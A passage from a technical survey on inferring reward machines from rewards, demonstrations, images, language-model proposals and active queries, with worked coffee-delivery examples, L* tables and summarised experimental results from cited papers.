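| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge, and not while wet | 15 |
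| Recharge, avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | 27 |

The true task scored highest despite the failed demonstration. Adding the memory rule to "recharge and avoid lava" raised the score from 4 to 27. On its own, the memory rule explained the demonstrations worse than random behaviour did, so a learner that tested the rules one at a time would have rejected it.

In a second test, with a single failed demonstration, the causal model still gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood of the alternatives. The older model rated it below random behaviour.

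### Finding candidates when the memory is unknown

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared only a handful of specifications they had written themselves. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) searches the space of automata instead. Its method, DISS, minimizes the size of the automaton plus the surprise (negative log-probability) of the demonstrations.

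Suppose the agent slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for the charger. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising, because a more direct route would also succeed. DISS therefore guesses that the direct route fails the task and adds it to a set of labelled examples. A SAT-based learner then samples a small automaton that fits these examples, and the process repeats. This turns demonstrations into accept-or-reject data, which passive automaton learning already handles. Because the guesses may be wrong, DISS sometimes returns to an earlier set of examples.

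Given the lava and recharging rules and one incomplete demonstration, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. It also learned the drying rule from two complete demonstrations, with no rules given. In both cases it found better automata sooner than a search that tried them in order of size. The learned automata still had some wrong transitions, partly because the resulting tasks looked the same within the planner's 15-step horizon. The experiments also removed blank tiles and collapsed repeated colours, which made it easier to infer what the machine should remember.

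### When a prior works better than hard constraints

Hard constraints work best with many demonstrations from an expert whose reasoning is difficult to model. Finding the machine's transitions then requires no environment model, and the solver can list every machine that fits, which shows how much ambiguity remains. But with few demonstrations, the confidence test may accept no negative examples, in which case a one-state machine satisfies every constraint even if the task needs memory.

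A prior combined with a model of the expert is the better choice when demonstrations are few, as long as the environment is known and the expert is reasonably predictable. This approach can combine weak evidence from many environment states and use failures. It also lets the user include knowledge such as "most labels don't matter" without ruling out exceptions. However, it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate machine, and the result depends on how rational the user assumes the expert to be.

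Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good priors essential for learning from one or two demonstrations, but leave open how to choose them. One possible source of priors is a description of the task in ordinary language. *L*LM* (2024) combines demonstrations with yes, no or unsure answers from a language model that has read such a description. Adding the description made the automaton easier to learn.

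A prior cannot make up for evidence missing from the demonstrations. Murjani and Patel prove for regular decision processes that if two models give the same probability to everything the recorded policy can produce, their posterior odds equal their prior odds at every sample size. The likelihoods cancel in the same way for two reward machines that predict the same expert behaviour. One can check for this problem by repeating the inference with a different reasonable prior. If the preferred machine changes, the demonstrations were not enough to decide between the machines.

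## Finding which events the machine should track

Nearly all the methods so far start with a list of events and a labelling function that detects them. That list determines which parts of the past can matter, because two histories with the same labels always lead to the same machine state. More data can't correct a bad list, although it may reveal that something is wrong.

### When a relevant event is missing

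Suppose the office grid has no coffee detector. The two routes from the first section then look like this:

| Route | Labels in order | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Via the coffee machine | –, –, –, –, office | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Straight down | –, –, office | 0, 0, 0 |

A machine can still fit these traces, because one route is longer than the other. The smallest such machine has three working states instead of two and cycles through them, advancing one state per empty label. It reaches the office in its third state after two empty labels and in its second state after four, so it can output a different reward for each route. The machine has no information about coffee and counts steps as a proxy.

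The proxy fails once the record also contains the equally long detour from the first section, which has the same labels but earns nothing. No machine of any size can then fit the record, and a search that adds a state after each failure would never stop. Looking for such pairs of traces before fitting anything avoids this. If the rewards are noise-free and the detectors reliable, one pair proves that the labels leave out something relevant.

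The problem is harder to notice in demonstrations because the learner estimates the expert's action probabilities by pooling all visits with the same label sequence. Without a coffee label, an expert who goes left before the coffee and down afterwards can look like one who chooses at random. Comparing the full sequences of environment states would reveal the difference.

### When the list is too long

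Listing every conceivable event causes other problems. Adding an event that can occur together with any of the others doubles the number of labels. In the office grid, going from 9 labels to 18 would raise the number of three-state transition tables from 7.6 trillion to about $5.8\times10^{25}$. The record must also contain evidence about each new transition.

A longer list also makes accidental fits more likely. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant events, and each occurs independently in a random half of the traces. With five traces, the probability that at least one occurs in exactly the same traces as "coffee" is about 96%. It falls to about 9% with ten traces and about 0.01% with twenty. A machine that tracks the wrong event can be just as small as the correct one, so preferring small machines doesn't help.

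Real events are rarely this independent. For example, walking through the doorway next to the coffee machine nearly always goes with getting coffee. Ruling out the doorway requires a trace in which the agent does one without the other, and thousands of ordinary traces may include no such trace.

### Learning labels and transitions together

Shehab and colleagues, in their April 2026 study, do without the list. Their learner sees environment states and the expert's action probabilities, but no rewards, labels or machine states. They describe the expert by a history policy

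$$\pi_h(a\mid s,\tau)=\pi\big(a\mid s,\delta_u^*(u_0,L(\tau))\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of environment states up to and including $s$, and $L(\tau)$ is the corresponding label sequence. Two histories still form a negative example if the expert acts differently after them in the same environment state. But the learner no longer knows which labels the histories contain.

The SAT solver therefore has two kinds of unknown. The variable $b_{ipj}$ is true if label $p$ takes machine state $i$ to machine state $j$, and $l_{pk}$ is true if environment state $k$ has label $p$. The constraints on transitions and negative examples carry over from the version with known labels, and so does the optional non-stuttering constraint, under which immediate repeats of a label have no effect. Two constraints are new:

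- **Labels.** Each environment state has exactly one label.
- **Anchoring.** Environment state 1 has label 1, which removes some solutions that differ only in the names of the labels.

To write the constraint on negative examples, let $B_p$ be the matrix of transitions for label $p$, as before. The machine's transitions when the agent enters environment state $k$ are then

$$M_k=\bigvee_p\big(B_p^{\top}\wedge l_{pk}\big).$$

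For a history $\tau=(k_1,\ldots,k_t)$, the vector $v_\tau=M_{k_t}\cdots M_{k_1}e_1$ has a single 1 at the machine state that the history reaches. Each negative example adds the constraint $v_\tau\neq v_{\tau'}$.

The coffee task shows how behaviour can reveal a label. The expert goes left from (4, 6) at the start of the episode, but goes down from the same cell after visiting the coffee machine at (3, 6). If the two cells had the same label, the machine would read it once in the first history and three times in the second. With non-stuttering, both histories would end in the same machine state, which contradicts the negative example. The coffee cell must therefore have its own label. Without non-stuttering, a three-state machine that counts steps would explain the behaviour just as well.

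The user must set an upper limit $u_{\max}$ on the number of machine states. The number of labels never needs to exceed the number of environment states $|S|$, since at worst every state has its own label.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to $|S|u_{\max}^2$ states contain all the available evidence. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side in the environment. Together they have at most $|S|u_{\max}^2$ combined states, so any longer history visits some combination twice. Removing the loop between the two visits changes neither machine's final state, so any long negative example that rules out the candidate has a shorter version that also rules it out.

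### Solutions that differ only in their names

The experiments used two tasks on a 4-by-4 grid, where the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell. In the warehouse task, the robot had to alternate between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding four danger cells. With histories of up to nine states, the solver found 12 solutions, all of which matched the true machine and labels except for the names used.

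In the patrol task, the robot had to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order. The solver found 36 solutions, again all equivalent. There are 36 because the three machine states other than the start can be named in six ways, and for each of these, the three labels that the anchoring constraint leaves free can also be named in six ways. The method recovered the labels equally well when the rooms had irregular shapes.

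These are strong results for such small tasks. With four labels and four machine states, the patrol task allows about 4.3 billion transition tables and a billion ways to label the cells. But the learned labels are only groups of cells. A person still has to recognize a group as a pickup point, and the groups don't show where the pickup point would be on another map.

### Choosing histories that split the candidates

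For four machine states and 16 cells, the sufficient depth is 256 states, and the number of histories grows exponentially with depth. At depth 9, the patrol task had 382,000 histories and 414 million negative examples, which took up 24.8 GB. The solver received only a random sample of 5,000 negative examples for each final cell.

Most long histories add nothing. If the extra steps leave the true machine in the same state as before, the longer history cannot produce a new kind of negative example. Shehab and colleagues therefore extend only selected histories:

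1. Solve the problem with all histories up to a modest starting depth, and collect the candidates that fit.
2. Take a sample of these candidates. Search at random for pairs of histories, one step longer, that end in the same environment state and that one of the candidates sends to the same machine state.
3. For each pair, count how many sampled candidates send the two histories to the same machine state and how many send them to different ones. The smaller count is the pair's score, so the best pairs split the sample in half.
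4. Look up the expert's behaviour for the 250 best pairs. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, add the pair as a negative example.
5. Solve again and go one step deeper, until the remaining candidates differ only in their names.

They compared this with querying random pairs:

| Task | Starting depth | Candidates at start | Sample size | Result | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
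| Warehouse | 3 | Over 150,000, of which 10,000 kept | 100 | All 15 trials converged by depth 12 | No useful constraints by depth 20 |
| Warehouse | 3 | Same | 50 | Converged by depth 18 | Same |
| Patrol | 6 | 1,152 | 200 | 96.6% of 30 trials converged by depth 13 | 378 candidates left on average at depth 13 |
| Patrol | 6 | 1,152 | 100 | 83.3% of 30 trials converged by depth 13 | Same |

A query eliminates candidates only if the expert acts differently after the two histories, so the search is much less efficient than repeated halving. Five perfect halvings would reduce 1,152 candidates to 36, but the budget allowed up to 1,750 queries over seven depths.

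In the patrol task, the active method stored 0.292 million negative examples at depth 13, in 0.147 GB. It took about 3,540 seconds on average, compared with 7,190 for the exhaustive method at depth 9. The queries could have added at most 1,750 negative examples, so nearly all the stored examples came from the starting depth. Solving the initial problem at that depth took 2,350 of the 3,540 seconds. The starting depth therefore largely determines how much time and memory the method needs.

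The method's biggest limitation is that it assumes the learner can look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history it chooses. Real demonstrations only provide estimates, which require many observations after each history, and exact sequences of cells recur even less often than label sequences. The method also needs a finite list of environment states, which rules out images and continuous positions. Shehab and colleagues add that their stopping rule may be too strict, since the search could stop once all the remaining candidates imply the same behaviour.

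### Events in continuous data

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* replaces the event list with a formula template. For an agent with coordinates $x$ and $y$, the template can be a box,

$$b_1\leq x<b_2\;\wedge\;b_3\leq y<b_4,$$

or everything outside a box. The solver chooses the boundaries together with the machine's transitions so that the machine reproduces the recorded rewards. The user chooses the template and, in the experiments, the number of formulas per machine state.

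The researchers tested this on an office task with three goals in order. On a grid, the learned machine was equivalent to the true one on every attainable sequence. In a continuous version, the box for the first goal differed from the true one by at most about 0.002 of a cell's width. This error made some predicted rewards wrong, but the agent still performed well. The method is guaranteed to find an equivalent machine only if the template can express the true conditions, so a poor template has the same effect as a missing event.

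Robot demonstrations can also help identify which events to track, because experts visit the important intermediate states more often than other states. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) recorded a person moving wooden blocks and clustered the positions of each block using DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without requiring the number of groups in advance. They discarded clusters that contained starting positions and treated the rest as subgoals.

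Their automaton has one state for each set of completed subgoals that appears in the demonstrations, so different orders can lead to the same state. How often each transition occurs shows which order the person preferred. From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the method found all six ways to interleave the four placements. When the yellow block was missing, a real robot arm used the automaton to choose another order.

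Building the automaton this way is fast. A SAT-based method given the same subgoals timed out on tasks with more than three subgoals. But the speed depends on a strong assumption that each subgoal counts only once per demonstration, so the automaton cannot represent an endless patrol. The user also has to decide which features to cluster.

### Events in images

In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Baert, Leroux and Simoens start from camera images of a simulated robot arm. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and DBSCAN clusters these lists. The frame closest to the centre of each cluster becomes the prototype for an event, which holds whenever the current frame is within a distance $\kappa$ of that prototype. A person can look at the prototypes to see what each event means.

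The method recovered the correct machine in all five block tasks, using one to six demonstrations per task. Placing three blocks in any order took six demonstrations, one for each order. The demonstrations came from a programmed expert, and the researchers tuned $\kappa$ and two clustering settings separately for each task. The minimum cluster size, for example, ranged from 15 to 110 frames. The results show that good settings exist, but they don't establish whether someone who doesn't know the correct machine would find them.

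Agents trained with the learned machines placed the blocks about as accurately as agents with the true machine. But the image comparison sometimes missed a correctly placed block. The machine then stayed in its old state, and the agent could be stuck until the end of the episode.

Clustering frequently visited states misses prohibitions, such as avoiding lava, because a careful expert never touches the lava and no cluster forms there. It can also turn a place where the robot pauses for technical reasons into a subgoal, which would give the machine memory the task doesn't require.

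### Neural reward machines

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, consider a learner that knows the machine but cannot recognize the events. It may know that the task is to reach a pickaxe, a door and lava in any order, without knowing what any of them looks like. A neural network assigns each image a probability $p_i$ for each symbol $i$, and the machine's state probabilities $q$ follow

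$$q^{(t)}=\sum_i p_i^{(t)}\,q^{(t-1)}M_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the transition matrix for symbol $i$. The predicted reward depends on $q^{(t)}$. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the network until the predicted rewards match the observed ones.

A single reward at the end provides too little information to find which events the machine should track. A failed episode reveals nothing, and a successful one shows only that the last image contained one of the three required items. Umili and colleagues therefore based rewards on how close the machine was to completing the task. In tests with five random seeds per task, their agents earned nearly as much reward as agents given correct labels, and usually more than agents with a recurrent network.

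The learned labels can be wrong and still predict those rewards correctly. In the example, swapping "pickaxe" and "door" changes no reward, because the order doesn't matter. The world also contains gems and empty cells, which are irrelevant to the task. There are six ways to permute the required items and four ways to relabel the other two symbols, so 24 labellings predict every reward correctly.

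Umili and colleagues call a wrong mapping an unremovable reasoning shortcut if no further episodes of the same task can rule it out. With five symbols there are 3,125 possible mappings. On average, about 27 fit every possible episode in their simpler tasks, and 6 did in tasks that also included things to avoid. These counts include the correct mapping. A shortcut is harmless in the task that produced it, but can cause failure if someone reuses the labels in a task where the pickaxe must come first.

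Training on several tasks may help, since two symbols that are interchangeable in one task may not be in another. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn one labelling function for many tasks, and reports that this reduces the problems with sparse rewards.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the transitions and outputs as well as the labels. Its agents generally received more reward during training than agents with recurrent networks, especially in tasks with things to avoid, where mistakes brought immediate penalties. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the learner received the true number of symbols. Training reward is also a weak test of the machine, because many combinations of labels and transitions can predict the same rewards.

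### Events and machines proposed by language models

If someone can describe the task in words, a language model can propose both the events and the machine. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a description and an image of the environment. The model wrote the machine, Python code to detect each event, and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticized the result over several rounds, and a person could intervene.

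People had to correct the output in three sets of tasks:

| Task | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | No event for dropping the key | Add a transition for losing the key |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | Too few intermediate rewards | Reward progress such as entering a new room |
| Robot manipulation | Rewards led the robot to grasp an object without moving it | Rescale the rewards |

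The dropped key is a typical missing event. Without it, the machine would still record that the agent had the key after the agent had put it down. The corrected machine also takes back the 0.1 reward for picking up the key when the agent drops it, so the agent cannot gain extra reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. Several other tasks, including one in a Minecraft-like world, needed no correction.

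Training agents with the generated machines provided another check. These agents solved three difficult grid tasks, as measured by the environment's own reward, while the alternatives made no progress. This shows that the machines were useful, but this check can miss an error that rarely matters during training.

For 1,000 further tasks, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It rated larger models much more reliable at writing correct machines and detection code. Nobody corrected these machines by hand. The judge also belonged to the same Qwen family as one of the best-scoring models, so the two may have made some of the same mistakes. Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones would show how reliable it is.

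Writing detection code requires access to the environment's internal variables, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes the machine and its list of events, and a vision-language model labels each image with the events that hold in it. These labels can serve several tasks, or train a smaller classifier that runs while the agent learns. *L*LM* adds demonstrations as a second source of evidence, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the language model's output.

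It makes sense to check the machine and the detectors separately. In the test with 1,000 tasks, one model, Mistral-Small, was better at writing valid machines than correct detection code. A person can often check a small machine by reading it, but checking a detector takes examples with known answers, including rare events such as a dropped key.

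## Asking questions that rule out wrong machines

Most of the methods so far can use only what the record contains. In the coffee task, the trace "office, office" distinguishes the machine that remembers coffee from the step counter, but it may never appear in the record, since an agent gains nothing by entering the office twice without coffee. A learner that can ask questions can request that trace.

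### How L* works

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm is the standard way to choose such questions. It learns an automaton from a teacher, which is any person or program that can answer membership and equivalence queries. The automaton only accepts or rejects sequences, so a membership query asks whether a sequence belongs to a target set, such as the sequences that complete a task. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a sequence the automaton classifies wrongly. The learner needs both kinds of query because finitely many membership answers generally cannot identify the whole set, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) points out.

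L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a history and each column for a continuation, and each cell holds the answer for its history followed by its continuation. Histories with identical rows share a state. The upper part of the table lists histories that represent the automaton's states. The lower part extends each of these by one label, which shows where the transitions lead.

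L* can build an automaton from the table once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If a row doesn't, a transition leads to an unknown state, so L* moves that row's history to the upper part. The table is consistent if any two upper histories with the same row still have matching rows after the same label is added to both. If they don't, L* adds a column for the continuation that exposes the difference.

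In the coffee task with the labels "coffee" and "office", each membership query can ask whether a sequence includes a delivery. L* first queries the empty sequence, "coffee" and "office", and the answer is "no" each time. The first automaton therefore has one state and never accepts. The teacher replies with the counterexample "coffee, office".

L* adds "coffee" and "coffee, office" to the upper part and asks four more questions to fill the new cells. Now the table is inconsistent. The empty history and "coffee" have the same row, but a visit to the office completes the task after only one of them. L* adds "office" as a column, which takes another four questions:

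| History | Then nothing | Then "office" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | No coffee |
| coffee | no | yes | Coffee |
| coffee, office | yes | yes | Delivered |
| office | no | no | No coffee |
| coffee, coffee | no | yes | Coffee |
| coffee, office, coffee | yes | yes | Delivered |
| coffee, office, office | yes | yes | Delivered |

The first three rows, which form the upper part of the table, all differ, so the table is consistent. Every lower row matches one of them, so it is also closed. The teacher accepts the resulting three-state automaton after 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The membership queries include the three traces of the characteristic sample, "coffee, office", "office, office" and "coffee, coffee, office", which L* found without being given the true machine.

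Suppose that the smallest correct automaton has $n$ states, that there are $k$ labels, and that no counterexample is longer than $m$ labels. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so there are at most $n-1$ of them, and the table never needs more than

$$(k+1)\,\big(n+m(n-1)\big)\,n$$

different sequences. For the example above, the limit is 63. With all nine labels of the office grid it is 210. This number grows only polynomially, whereas finding the smallest machine for an arbitrary fixed record is NP-hard.

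### Testing in place of an equivalence query

Nobody can answer an equivalence query without knowing the true machine, so practitioners approximate the query by systematic testing, as *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes. They look for a sequence on which the proposed automaton fails, and accept the automaton if they find none.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, identified which guarantees still hold after this substitution. They wrote L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved that it always stops and never returns an automaton with more states than the smallest correct one. Both results hold even with incomplete testing, as long as the membership answers are correct, some finite automaton fits them all, and every counterexample is genuine.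 Correctness also requires a teacher that never approves a wrong automaton, which random tests cannot guarantee. A wrong automaton that passes the tests always has too few states, so it lacks some of the memory the task needs.

A weaker standard is that the automaton is probably approximately correct, which Angluin (1987), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares with equivalence queries. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* gives a rule for how many random sequences this takes. The $k$th test needs at least

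$$\frac1\epsilon\Big(\ln\frac1d+k\ln2\Big)$$

sequences for the final machine to have an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-d$. For an error rate of 1% and a probability of 95%, that is 369 sequences in the first test and 647 in the fifth. The error rate applies only to sequences drawn in the same way as the test sequences. If those rarely include a broken decoration, the machine can pass every test and still treat decorations wrongly.

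### Steering an agent through the question

To find out what "coffee, coffee, office" earns, an agent has to make that sequence happen in its environment. Gaon and Brafman let their agent try a limited number of times and recorded the answer as "no" if it never succeeded. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the agent to produce the sequence.

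Their membership query is a sequence of labels with proposed rewards, such as "coffee" with 0 and then "office" with 1. For each query, the method builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent produces the next label in the sequence. The agent learns from these rewards with a separate set of Q-values, so its policy for the real task doesn't change. The answer is "yes" if the agent produces the labels and the real task gives the proposed rewards, and "no" if a reward differs. After 500 episodes without a result, the answer is also "no", but the method corrects it if a matching trace turns up later. Instead of an equivalence query, the agent practises the real task with the current machine until the machine mispredicts a reward, as in JIRP.

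The temporary machine can give full reward for a sequence other than the queried one. It ignores any label that isn't next on the list, so an agent that collects mail between the coffee machine and the office still earns the full reward for "coffee, office". The query remains unanswered because the agent has actually produced "coffee, mail, office".

Sequences that the environment can never produce cause a deeper problem. Four of the 11 questions in the coffee example continue after the delivery, when a real episode would be over. Or suppose the agent can collect the mail only once per episode. It can produce "coffee, mail" but not "coffee, mail, mail", so the second query gets the answer "no" after 500 failures. The histories "coffee" and "coffee, mail" then have different rows, so the learner gives them separate states. This memory is spurious because the mail doesn't affect any reward.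 It doesn't harm the reward predictions, but it makes the machine larger and misleading to read.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with JIRP on five tasks, with ten runs each. The table shows how many training steps each method took on average to reach an optimal policy:

| Task | With queries | JIRP | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A, B, A, C in order | 0.2 million | Not reached | 1 million |
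| Visit B, C, A repeatedly | 1.8 million | Not reached | 2 million |
| Visit C, B, A, B, C, A in order | 4.0 million | 4.5 million | 6 million |
| Collect materials and build a hammer | 0.19 million | Not reached | 0.4 million |
| Collect materials and build a spear | 0.17 million | Not reached | 0.25 million |

Neither the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues nor a standard deep learning agent given its past states reached an optimal policy within these limits. The results favour asking questions, but only the third task shows by how much. The paper's introduction describes the method's smallest advantage as 88.8% faster, apparently because 4.0 million is about 89% of 4.5 million, but the actual saving is about 11%. Xu and colleagues also prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes correct labels, rewards that never vary for the same history, and the same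 impractically long episodes as JIRP's proof.

### When the same question has several answers

Suppose the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee, which the office rejects. The sequence "coffee, office" then earns 1 on most attempts and 0 on the others, so a question about its reward has no single correct answer. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce probabilistic reward machines, in which the same label can lead from one state to several others, each with its own probability. Stochastic reward machines instead keep the transitions fixed and let the reward values vary.

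The learner again steers the agent with a temporary machine, but it repeats each query and stores how often each reward occurred. Two cells of the table differ if, for some reward, the observed frequencies $f$ and $f'$ satisfy

$$|f-f'|>\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac2\alpha}\,\left(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac1{\sqrt{N'}}\right),$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are the numbers of samples. The value of $\alpha$ is $1/M^3$, where $M$ is the total number of samples so far, so the test becomes stricter as the data accumulate.

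With 20,000 samples in total, the learner needs 76 samples of each history to distinguish one that earns the reward 90% of the time from one that never does. Distinguishing a 90% reward rate from an 80% rate takes about 6,100 samples of each. With fewer samples, the learner treats the two histories as the same, so the machine it learns omits small differences in reliability. The agent must repeat the whole sequence for every sample.

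Velasquez and colleagues also fit a machine without queries, using 10,000 episodes of an optimal policy. The machine correctly shows that some deliveries fail, but it contains nothing about decorations because the policy never steps on one.

### A demonstrator who tries things out

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person can answer the queries. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) ask a demonstrator to carry out a sequence of subgoals and report whether it completed the task. If it did, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of that sequence. If the demonstrator cannot carry out the sequence, this counts as a "no", which can create the same kind of spurious memory as before.

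L* turns the answers into an automaton. A neural network then learns a reward function from the demonstrations, with the automaton's state as one of its inputs. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the method simulates the policy to find a sequence the automaton misclassifies, then starts a new round of questions.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated aircraft that had to visit regions of four types. In the hardest task, it had to visit types 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 in that order, and any other order meant permanent failure. An early automaton accepted the right sequence but allowed the aircraft to start again after a mistake. Later questions corrected this, and the method found the right automaton for all three tasks in at most three rounds. In ten new environments, the policy for the hardest task succeeded 96% of the time. A learner with one memory bit per region type succeeded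 11% of the time, because one bit cannot record whether the aircraft has visited type 0 once or twice. In an easier task without repeated regions, the policy succeeded 95% of the time and the learner 93%.

The method stops asking questions once the policy succeeds often enough, so it tests the policy more thoroughly than the automaton. If the policy never made a mistake, the method would have no reason to correct the rule about starting again. The method also needs an environment that reports whether the task is complete. If only the demonstrator can judge this, their judgment has to replace the environment's report.

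### Comparing two sequences

REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replaces membership queries with comparisons. The teacher says which of two sequences is better, or that they are equally good.

A comparison doesn't reveal a value, so REMAP fills its table with variables. If two sequences are equally good, REMAP gives their cells the same variable. If one is better, it stores an inequality. It can then compare variables to check whether the table is closed and consistent, just as L* compares answers. Finally, a constraint solver finds numbers that satisfy the inequalities.

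In the coffee example, REMAP would build the same table with $x$ in place of "no", $y$ in place of "yes", and the constraint $x<y$. If the only possible values are 0 and 1, the constraint determines both. If the value 2 is also possible, three assignments fit, and the solver may choose the wrong one. If it does, the teacher returns a counterexample with its true value, which REMAP adds to the constraints.

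With $n$ states and $v$ possible values, REMAP needs at most $n+v-1$ equivalence queries and returns the smallest correct machine. The number of comparisons is also polynomial, because REMAP sorts the sequences instead of comparing every pair. In the experiments, $N$ sequences took about $0.21\,N\ln N$ comparisons. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would use 1,000 membership queries.

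Across 14 office and crafting tasks, with 100 runs per task, REMAP always found the correct machine when it used exact equivalence queries. When it used random tests instead, the share of correct machines approached 100% as the number of test sequences grew, but REMAP also made many more comparisons.

The teacher in these tests was a program that never contradicted itself. A person would have to be equally consistent and also recognize exact ties. Someone who slightly prefers the faster of two deliveries would give the deliveries different variables, and the learner would then track speed as well. The person would also have to supply the true value of each counterexample, which is the kind of judgment that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

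### Asking fewer questions

L* queries every transition, even if the answer is easy to guess, which makes it sensitive to mistakes. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 11 answers in the coffee example are correct is about 90%. For 210 questions, it falls to 12%.

A single mistake can also be hard to notice. Suppose the teacher wrongly says that "coffee, coffee, office" doesn't complete the task. The row for "coffee, coffee" then matches the row for the empty history, so a second visit to the coffee machine appears to take the coffee away. The table is still closed and consistent, and the automaton has the right number of states. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 12% to about 94% if the mistakes were independent, but someone who misunderstands the task will usually repeat the same answer.

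Candidate elimination uses only questions that separate machines still under consideration. It finds two of the smallest machines that fit the data, queries a sequence on which they differ, and repeats. After the traces "office" and "coffee, office", the coffee task needs only two such questions: "office, office" and "coffee, coffee, office". Shehab and colleagues use the same principle when the labels are unknown. Each question requires a solver run, and the method ignores larger machines as long as a smaller one fits.

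*L*LM* tested both strategies on the earlier recharge task, including the rules about lava and drying off, with a language model as the teacher. The learner had two demonstrations, and the model had a written description of the rules. In each round, the learner could ask the model up to 32 questions. DISS, the earlier method for turning demonstrations into labelled examples, supplied further examples.

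The search never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one unless it asked the model questions, and many runs that did so found exactly the right automaton. The demonstrations still mattered, because even with the full description the search took 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton. Candidate elimination did at least as well as L* in every setting, and its advantage was greatest when the description left out the drying rule or the model couldn't answer "unsure".

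The option to answer "unsure" helped because the model otherwise guessed about cases that the description didn't cover. Candidate elimination can skip such a question and ask another. L* needs every cell filled, so "unsure" was counted as "no". The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. But even with a current model, L* would ask more questions that don't matter than candidate elimination would, and the model could answer any of them wrongly.

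### When to ask and when to collect more traces

Machines should be fitted to the existing traces before any questions are asked, because this shows which distinctions are still open. If two of the machines disagree only on sequences that the environment cannot produce, an agent cannot determine which is right, and its failure to produce such a sequence shouldn't count as a "no". A person can still say what they would want in that case.

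Directed queries are most useful when the sequence being tested is rare, the agent can restart at will, and rewards don't vary. If ordinary exploration produces the sequence once in 10,000 episodes, a query that takes 500 episodes is worthwhile. If it produces the sequence once in 50, waiting takes fewer episodes, and the other 49 still help train the policy. Waiting also makes sense when rewards vary a lot, because common histories accumulate the necessary samples during ordinary exploration.

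Neither approach can make up for a missing event, so any gap in the event list needs fixing first.

When the teacher is a person, it is better to ask a few questions that distinguish between specific candidate machines and to accept "unsure" as an answer. If the person struggles to assign numbers, comparisons are worth trying, provided they know what counts as a tie. It also helps to ask the most important questions again in different words, or to have the person carry out the sequence. Traces the learner hasn't used make a good final test because they may contain sequences that none of the questions covered.

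## How much of the machine the data can determine

Even unlimited data with correct labels and noise-free rewards usually fit more than one reward machine. The machines that fit can differ in four ways, listed here from harmless to serious:

| What differs | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the machine states | The state for having coffee is number 2 in one machine and number 3 in another | Nothing |
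| Behaviour on label sequences that the environment cannot produce | The effect of a second mail pickup in a building with only one letter | Nothing, until someone uses the machine in another environment |
| Reward values with the same optimal policy | A bonus that later charges cancel | The agent may plan badly if the discount factor changes |
| Memory with the same optimal policy | A cancelled bonus for an errand that has nothing to do with the task | The learned machine lacks a distinction that the true reward makes |

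Reward traces that cover every attainable sequence leave open only the names and the behaviour on unattainable sequences. Demonstrations can leave all four open.

The state names matter only for counting solutions. If the start state is always number 1, an $n$-state machine has $(n-1)!$ numberings, which a solver lists as separate solutions. A breadth-first search that tries the labels in a fixed order gives each machine a standard numbering, based on the order in which it first reaches the states. Two machines differ only in names if and only if their transition tables are identical under this numbering.

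### Same rewards and same behaviour

For reward traces, two machines are equivalent if they output the same rewards on every attainable label sequence. JIRP's final machine is correct in this sense.

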